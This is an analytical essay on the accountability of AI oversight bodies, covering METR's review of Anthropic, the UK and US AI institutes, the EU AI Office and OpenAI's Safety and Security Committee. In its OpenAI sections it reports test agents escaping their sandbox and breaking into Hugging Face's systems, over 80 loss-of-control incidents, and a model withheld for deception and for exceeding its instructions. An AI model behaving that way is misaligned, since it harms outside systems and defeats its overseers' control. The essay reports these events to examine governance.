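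According to METR, Anthropic said it cut confidential details that might help other companies speed up their own work. This is a serious reason, because if AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, a public account of how one company achieved it could spread the danger as well as help Anthropic's competitors. The reason applies better to progress in algorithms than to forecasts, although a forecast can also show rivals what is possible. But Anthropic alone decided which details fit that reason, and a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence would give the same one. METR's table shows which subjects are missing, but readers can't tell from it whether the cuts were fair.

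Anthropic's control extended beyond the text to what METR studied. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers know about this because METR disclosed it. There may have been an ordinary explanation. But a company that decides what an overseer studies has control over its findings, and this is likely to draw less criticism than a redaction because readers tend not to notice the absence of a result that was never produced.

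### Whether METR is captured

Some weeks before the assessment appeared, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff, was too close to the company socially, and had no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggested that the rules for accountants would require many of METR's people to recuse themselves.

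The social ties are a weakness of the kind Kwak described. One team member had also been discussing a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. Such a review can catch bias in what the person wrote, but it would probably miss questions they chose not to ask.

Money is less of a concern than access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. In August, METR reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. An organisation with that much support can keep operating without a company's favour, but no donor can replace the access that company provides. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect what companies let it see in future.

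METR's published record does not look like that of a captured body. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a staff survey the company relied on was too small and too vaguely worded to be much evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

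The August dispute was over a small difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Nobody outside Anthropic could have made that correction without access to the private version.

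METR's judgements also vary from case to case, which suggests that it is not merely being polite. In March, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR's complaint about redactions in November carries more weight because it had not complained every time.

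Gyges is therefore right about METR's authority but, on this evidence, too pessimistic about its candour. The case would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Anthropic clearly acted to limit what METR could publish, and the public lost information that it had some interest in having, but nothing suggests that METR shifted its conclusions towards the company's. The arrangement still leaves an honest evaluator dependent on the company's goodwill, and it would be hard to spot a less honest one.

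In a commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the full version. A subpoena would let someone other than Anthropic judge the redactions without revealing the material to its competitors, as long as the members of Congress who read it kept it confidential.

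### Signs that could separate capture from honest agreement

Outsiders could look for these signs that an overseer agrees with a company because of capture:

- Errors run in one direction. When a second team repeats the tests, honest mistakes should favour the company about as often as they hurt it. Results that cluster just inside a limit, as they did in Gujarat, are especially suspicious.
- Evaluators that depend on a company's permission rate its models as safer than evaluators that don't. This comparison needs at least one tester with a legal right of access, or models that anyone can download.
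- Findings soften when access is due for renewal or when staff are looking for jobs, much as patent examiners became more generous when firms were hiring.
- The overseer stops asking for things. A public log of the checks it requested, and of those the company refused or dropped, would make this visible.
- Redactions remove embarrassing evidence more often than commercially useful evidence. Only a reader with both versions can tell.
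- Companies cut off evaluators who criticise them. Anthropic did not do this to METR, which got its deeper access in August, three months after its adverse review.
- Later events repeatedly contradict the overseer's reassurances, and it does not go back to explain why.

An honest overseer might show one of these signs by bad luck, but several together, over several years and several companies, would be hard to explain without capture. METR does well on the signs that outsiders can observe. Outsiders can't check the first sign for the November assessment, because nobody outside METR and Anthropic has the data to repeat the assessment.

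## Government AI institutes: who they answer to

Politicians decide who runs a government AI institute, what it spends and whether it continues. The institute also usually needs companies' permission to study their models. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States are both in this position. METR, which is outside government, needs the same permission, but no minister can replace its leaders or cut its funds. The European Union has given its AI Office legal powers over companies, but has kept it inside the European Commission.

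### Where AISI sits

Rishi Sunak's government launched AISI in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had started that year with £100 million. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes AISI as the world's first state-sponsored body for the safety of advanced AI. AISI is a unit inside a ministry, and Parliament has never passed a law establishing it, so ministers could rename, merge or close it without a vote.

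Since July 2026 it has been unclear which ministry the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) answers to. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham had merged the science department, which held AISI, with the business department and moved digital policy to the culture department. According to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026), ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a ministry. On 30 November, AISI's website still listed it under the old science department.

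AISI is probably formally part of the merged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has posts in both that department and the Cabinet Office, and the Cabinet Office announced the most recent change in AISI's leadership. MPs need to know which minister answers to Parliament for AISI.

AISI has hardly any legal protections, and hardly any legal duties either:

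| | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | No set process | Ministers and the Cabinet Office announce senior posts |
| Removal | No fixed term or list of grounds | Directors probably have the same employment rights as other officials |
| Budget | No guaranteed sum | Ministers set it within a department's spending |
| Access to models | No power to compel | Companies share models by agreement |
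| Publication | No right or duty to publish | AISI publishes research and some test results |
| Parliament | No duty to report | Committees invite its directors to give evidence |

Ministers may reject the OBR's advice, as they may AISI's, but the law gives the OBR both protections and duties. No law requires AISI to re-examine past results or let anyone review its methods. People who want AISI to be more independent and people who want it to be more accountable could therefore both start with a statute that gives it protections and duties.

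MPs can still question AISI. After chasing AISI for a meeting in September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard evidence on 13 October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about how they work with AISI, and then AISI, so MPs could compare the companies' account with AISI's on the same day. The Commons science committee also writes to Narayan about AI. Two committees may find out more than one would, though each could leave an awkward question to the other.

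### A new name and a narrower remit

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included a new partnership with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests.

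Kyle removed a subject from AISI's focus by press release. AISI went on testing models, and an elected minister has a fair claim to set priorities for a small public body. But a future minister could remove cyberattacks or loss of control in the same way. A statute could let ministers set broad priorities in a published document, which Parliament could debate, and leave the choice of tests to the directors.

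### Access by agreement

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. AISI's position looked weaker later in the year. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the Prime Minister about the report in the Commons.

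In September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A British law might have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House, but it would also have left them facing conflicting demands from two governments.

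Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest that it do more research on ways to verify what AI systems are doing, and that it help British AI-testing firms grow. They acknowledge that helping these firms would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. It would also give AISI an industry to promote. If its officials set the standards that help these firms win contracts, they may be slow to criticise the firms' work.

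In at least one case, a company that had given AISI access released a model after AISI had found weaknesses in its safeguards. Such a release isn't necessarily reckless, since the company may have fixed the weaknesses or had good reason to think the remaining risk was small. Outsiders could judge this better if AISI always published what it had found and whether it had tested any fixes.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

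AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Burnham in a letter on 29 November 2026 that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were very uncertain about this. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They added that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

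Officials who can write this to a Prime Minister, and see it published the next day, have some independence in practice. But the letter was an easy test of it, because Burnham was already preparing to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. He presented four principles to MPs alongside the letter, and told them that his intervention had come partly from AISI, according to Byrne's transcript. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the letter changed his mind or supported a decision he had already made.

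A letter that contradicted government policy would be a harder test. One of Burnham's four principles was that independent experts should check whether developers manage risks properly, perhaps from inside the companies. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said testing before release should not become a legal duty. If AISI's directors thought voluntary testing was too weak, they would have to disagree publicly with a minister who may be responsible for their institute, and no statute would protect their jobs.

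### Officials with more than one post

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. She then stepped back for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) did not mention a fixed term or a competition for the vice-chair post.

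If a senior AISI official also advises the Prime Minister, a worrying test result can reach Downing Street within hours, from someone who understands it. But the adviser also helps to make policy that the tests may call into question. Narayan credited Leung with securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK. There is no evidence that this work influenced AISI's findings, but the objection to Leung's two posts is similar to the one people would raise if the Chancellor's economic adviser also helped to run the OBR. AISI could keep its direct line to the Prime Minister and still bar its senior staff from holding policy posts.

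Matt Clifford, who joined Anthropic while chairing the research agency ARIA, was another former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. The case involves the same small group of people who move between government and AI companies. In June, a former minister praising AISI in the House of Lords cited Clifford as an apolitical official with experience in the field, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Peers who remembered that remark in September might have wondered how much weight to give his views.

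In her House of Commons letter about Clifford's appointment, Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, also asked what conflict-of-interest assessment had been done beforehand and what would stop Anthropic from getting commercially valuable information through ARIA. Recusal alone cannot prevent this, because people can't forget what they have read. Rishi Sunak also joined Anthropic, as a senior adviser, but after leaving government. Clifford's case is harder because he kept a public post. The committee that reviewed Sunak's appointment considered his past decisions about the AI industry, according to *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*.

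A ban on outside posts would make it harder for AISI to recruit, since it already pays less than companies do. Publishing its staff's outside interests and recusals would have few drawbacks and would let MPs ask about conflicts before an appointment, while ministers can still change their minds.

### Whether Britain needs a separate regulator

The business committee's report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Several concern AISI directly:

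- No law lets public officials demand access to a model.
- Nobody independent has to verify a company's safety claims.
- Companies don't have to produce safety evidence before release or report incidents.
- The government cannot halt a dangerous deployment.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also argued that a government accountable to Parliament, informed by research, must decide what risk is acceptable. This would leave AISI in an advisory role. The committee proposed five approaches together, including new legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention, because it thought none was enough alone.

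Someone would have to enforce these rules. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had already called in September for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

The main reason to keep such a regulator separate from AISI is to encourage candour. Companies are likely to show more to testers who cannot fine them, and testers are likely to report more frankly when they don't also have to defend a penalty in court. A separate regulator would also have a reason to notice if AISI became too friendly with the companies. AISI could concentrate on science while the regulator handled evidence, appeals and other legal work.

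The benefit shrinks if AISI passes its findings to the regulator, because companies would know that anything they showed AISI might lead to a fine. But if the law kept the findings secret, the regulator would need its own testers, and the two bodies would compete for the same few experts. Constantin reports that officials already fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. A former minister raised a different objection in the June Lords debate, preferring existing regulators to apply common principles within their own fields. That suits the use of AI in medicine or banking, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for a general-purpose model before anyone uses it.

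Sharing some results with the regulator might work better than sharing all or none. AISI could keep routine results confidential for a while but be required to report dangers above a published threshold, so companies would know what would trigger a referral. Honest measurements led to change in the Gujarat pollution audits, but AISI's can do so only if it has some link to the regulator.

### The government's reply

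Ministers had not settled on a position during the autumn. In September, Narayan (2026) told the business committee that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

The same month, the government tabled a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, order developers to run tests, and penalise those that refused, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith complained that the clause arrived so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to scrutinise it.

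That complaint is fair even if the powers are sensible. As Smith describes it, the clause also gives the decision to the government, not AISI, so a minister could order or refuse a test that AISI wanted. A statute for AISI could let its directors request a test in writing and require the minister to give reasons for refusing.

In December, Reynolds objected that a law on testing could cause Britain to lose access to the most advanced models. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives a rough idea of the risk. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, which has a detailed AI law. The gap between Britain and the EU may be due to regulation, but the EU also differs in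 other ways, and Britain had delays without such a law.

Those figures cover products on sale, not AISI's early access. Banning companies from selling a model in Britain until AISI has tested it would give them a reason to cooperate, but some might sell elsewhere first. Ministers would then have to choose between late access for British users and weaker tests. Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, so the formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027.

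### CAISI

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency within the US Commerce Department. President Biden's administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and gave it new tasks, including guarding American companies against what the department saw as burdensome foreign regulation. This conflicts with its testing work, because the same officials may have to report that a company's model is dangerous and argue abroad that rules on it are unnecessary.

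Congress had no vote on the change because it had not established the institute by law. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* urged Congress to establish the institute in law and to fund nonpartisan technical experts. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and others had tried to establish and fund the institute through a spending bill the year before.

A later bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. Some legislators wanted more, but a procedural rule blocked amendments above a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Britain started its taskforce in 2023 with much more, £100 million. Congress can also question Commerce officials about CAISI in hearings, and the department's inspector general can audit it, but nobody has to publish CAISI's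 findings.

CAISI has nevertheless gained wide access to models. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements to share unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Some developers gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that it could look for national security risks.

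The Next Web suggested that companies signed partly to show they were cooperating before the government forced them to. If so, CAISI owes its access to companies' fear of stricter measures, and they may share less if that fear fades. The arrangement also gives the White House considerable influence over CAISI, because companies will watch what the President wants as closely as what CAISI asks for.

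The White House has also considered giving the work to others. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites a May *New York Times* report on one option, under which the National Security Agency, the National Cyber Director's office and the director of national intelligence would oversee the review of new models. Intelligence officials know more about foreign threats than a standards agency does, but they could classify most of what they found, and only a few members of Congress could then question them about it.

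The White House also discussed a voluntary review process with the leading companies and did not publish its terms. Only the companies taking part would know them, according to the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*. It is easy to defend keeping a test that involves weapons secret, but much harder to justify keeping the rules for testing secret, because nobody outside the process can tell whether officials applied the same standard to each company.

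No statute gives CAISI's director a fixed term, and *Trump v. Slaughter* may limit how far Congress could protect the post. With less legal risk, Congress could require CAISI to list its completed assessments and to tell a named committee when a company released a model despite a serious finding.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission powers that AISI and CAISI lack. The Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. The AI Office, which does this work, is part of the Commission's staff, so the Commission chooses its head and sets its budget.

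The EU therefore put testing and enforcement in one office, the combination that advocates of a separate British regulator want to avoid. This arrangement has two partial safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice can review fines and cancel, reduce or increase them. The Act also creates a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

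An alert lets the panel's experts, who are outside the hierarchy, put a danger on record even when the office would rather not deal with it. The Commission may investigate after informing a board of national representatives, but it does not have to. The EU could strengthen the panel by making the Commission reply to each alert with reasons and publish the reply with any commercial secrets removed. The Commission also selects the panel's members, so a Commission that disliked alerts could look for experts less willing to issue them when the current members' terms ended.

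## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: who it answers to

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, at least on paper, stop OpenAI from releasing a model, which gives it more power over releases than AISI, CAISI or METR has. The scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office can warn that a model is dangerous but cannot keep it off the market. But the committee's members are directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the main outsiders who can demand answers about its work are the attorneys general of two American states.

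### A committee inside a nonprofit that controls a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most fields, benefits all of humanity. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a separate business, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Through a special class of shares, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

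The committee is part of the Foundation's board, not the company's. It reviews how the company develops and releases models, and it can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist.

The terms OpenAI agreed with the two states do not specify who appoints or removes the committee's members. The Foundation's board defined the committee's powers in a September 2024 resolution, and boards normally choose the members of their own committees, so the board can presumably replace them. Nonprofit boards also usually fill their own vacancies. A member who blocked a valuable release would therefore depend on fellow directors to keep her seat, and most of them also sit on the company's board. The terms give her no fixed tenure or protection from removal.

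Formal power over OpenAI has failed before. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The episode set off the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The committee's veto is less vulnerable to such pressure than the power to dismiss Altman, because staff are unlikely to resign over one delayed model. A long block on a model that investors were counting on could still meet similar resistance.

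### The agreement with California and Delaware

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Two attorneys general had a legal interest in stopping this. California's supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) put it. In October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised plan, on conditions. California's are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), and these clauses bear on the committee:

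- **Motive.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The same rule covers the committee's decisions.
- **Approval.** The committee stays with the nonprofit, and a contract must give it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send that contract to the attorney general.
- **Separation.** The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.
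- **Access.** The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. The company must also give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- **Notice.** The Foundation must warn the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. It must give 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in its own rights over the company's board or a move out of California.
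- **Meetings and experts.** The company's senior managers must be available to the attorney general every quarter. The attorney general can demand information about any transaction that needs 21 days' notice, and hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

The chair has better access than most outside overseers, but that access depends on what managers tell the board. If a safety problem never reaches the board, the chair has no automatic way of learning about it.

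California's notice clause protects the committee's authority but not its members. The board could replace Kolter with someone more accommodating without changing the committee's written powers. Delaware's broader requirement for notice of significant governance changes might cover this. Notice is not a veto, but it gives the states time to go to court before a change takes effect.

California secured twice-yearly meetings with Foundation directors, but these are with members of the Mission & Strategy Committee, not the Safety and Security Committee. An attorney general who wanted to question Kolter would have to ask separately.

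California also has a financial interest in OpenAI. According to the memorandum, the company brings the state thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. The memorandum's first clause keeps both headquarters in California. An attorney general who pressed the company too hard might be blamed if it later left.

### What the committee is known to have done

When the states approved the plan, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter gave some evidence to the contrary in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said that the company had not resisted. Not For Private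 Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, reported this testimony and counted it in OpenAI's favour.

Kolter's account shows that the committee uses its power, but not how much that power can achieve. In the testimony that the coalition quotes, he did not name the models or give the reasons. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for short delays that were easy to accept. The high acceptance rates of ombudsmen's recommendations raise the same doubt.

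In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. In late June, staff had already linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping was not required. They resumed testing in July after repairing a crashed server. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. If the committee knew, it shares responsibility for letting the tests continue and is now overseeing an inquiry into its own decisions. Otherwise, the access that the states negotiated did not work when it was most needed.

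The committee's limited resources make the second possibility quite plausible. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. His description reasonably reflects where the researchers work, but it omits the nonprofit's duty to check them.

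Without staff, the committee has to rely on the company's own safety teams. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. According to an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the company named Saachi Jain as the head of safety to whom the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report. Neither side disputes that different senior staff are responsible for different risks, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. It matters more to the committee whether someone still brings the assessments of these risks together, which Jain may do, though she also works for the company.

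OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too risky to develop or release, was also out of date. As of September 2026, OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring, and it did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. It also lacked specific safeguards for models at the "Critical" level, which OpenAI had planned to add before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it released GPT-6 Astra that month. OpenAI had promised in August to strengthen its safeguards and update the framework. Still, the committee could refuse a release more easily if it had an agreed standard to cite.

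### Paul Christiano and the boards

On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had advised the US government, joined the Foundation's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years, and stressed that these figures were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably, and wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices.

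Christiano protects the committee's independence better than another executive would have. He has published such a high estimate of the risk that he would find it awkward to approve a dangerous release quietly. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee earns little credit for decisions it keeps private, even good ones.

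His appointment also gave the Foundation a second director who serves only on its board, about six weeks before the deadline. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board, but OpenAI added a new person instead. Even critics accept that this met the requirement, although *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' review of the agreement's first year, calls it the bare minimum. By its count, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

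The two boards overlap so much that the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors is nearly useless as a threat, because a majority would have to vote against themselves or their colleagues. The directors' outside interests are another problem. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain, and Taylor runs an OpenAI partner. Customers may want safe products as much as anyone, but they also have a reason to want the next model soon.

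Defenders of overlapping boards could say that directors who know the business judge it better. Directors who sat only on the Foundation's board might have been the last to hear about the problems in the summer. That is a reason to give the Foundation's own directors more staff and better access, which the agreement already allows them to demand.

### The release that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain said it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its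 instructions in pursuit of a task.

Withholding a finished model costs money, and a company that cared only about profit would have tried harder to justify releasing it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI a fair bit of credit, but called the decision to scrap the model "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

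Jain gave the public explanation, and OpenAI has not made clear what part the committee played. Kolter and his colleagues may have demanded the decision, approved it after managers made it, or only heard about it. Managers had their own reasons to be careful, since California had announced an investigation into OpenAI earlier that month.

The withheld release is only weak evidence that the committee has real influence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the committee has real influence or none. Suppose also that OpenAI would withhold a model like this nine times in ten if the committee were influential, and six times in ten if it were powerless but a state investigation was under way. News of the withheld release should then raise the reader's confidence in the committee's influence from 50 per cent to 60. That confidence would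 rise close to 100 per cent if OpenAI published a dated record showing that the committee had refused approval while managers wanted to go ahead.

### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), a commentary that sides with the researchers, quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI has also said it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It reportedly checked their phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with a researcher at an outside safety group (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*).

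Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two other groups at the company. They deny leaking to the press and write that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the July incident, when, by his account, OpenAI was still writing its rules on such work. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email through access that the IT department had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and believed that senior people supported this.

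Outsiders cannot settle who is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and disappearing messages make it hard to check what its staff have shared. But if the rules were as unclear as the researchers claim, dismissal was harsh. Either way, the dismissals matter to the committee. It has no staff of its own, so it needs employees to tell it what managers have left out, and people who have just watched three colleagues lose their jobs may be more careful about whom they talk to. The committee could investigate the dismissals and publish whether the company applied a clear rule, without revealing confidential details.

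The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce were starting this work, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. If these assessors can report directly to the committee, they could give it evidence unfiltered by managers.

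### The states step in

Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that Delaware's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring. California had issued its own subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the company, alleging that they had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

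Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and civil penalties. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

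### Attorneys general as account-holders

A state attorney general meets Bovens's definition of an account-holder, with the power to demand answers, judge them and seek consequences in court. If the complaint is accurate, the gap between 80 incidents and 27 is a strong argument for that power, because neither the public nor outside evaluators had been able to compel disclosure of the figure. Voters can replace both attorneys general, although Delaware's million or so residents are a narrow electorate for an official who represents humanity.

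The arrangement also leaves the committee to make its own judgements, since neither state claimed a right to tell it which models to stop. An attorney general who sues over misleading statements or missing safeguards is judging conduct, though a court order imposing particular safeguards would come closer to dictating decisions.

The main weakness is timing. When Bonta accepted the restructuring, he said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). He sued more than a year later, four months after the break-in. The quarterly meetings were supposed to give the state earlier warning, but nothing about their content is public, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI kept quiet about its problems or California failed to ask.

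The penalties may not deter much either. California's unfair competition law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, while the Foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The orders and the claim on profits probably matter more.

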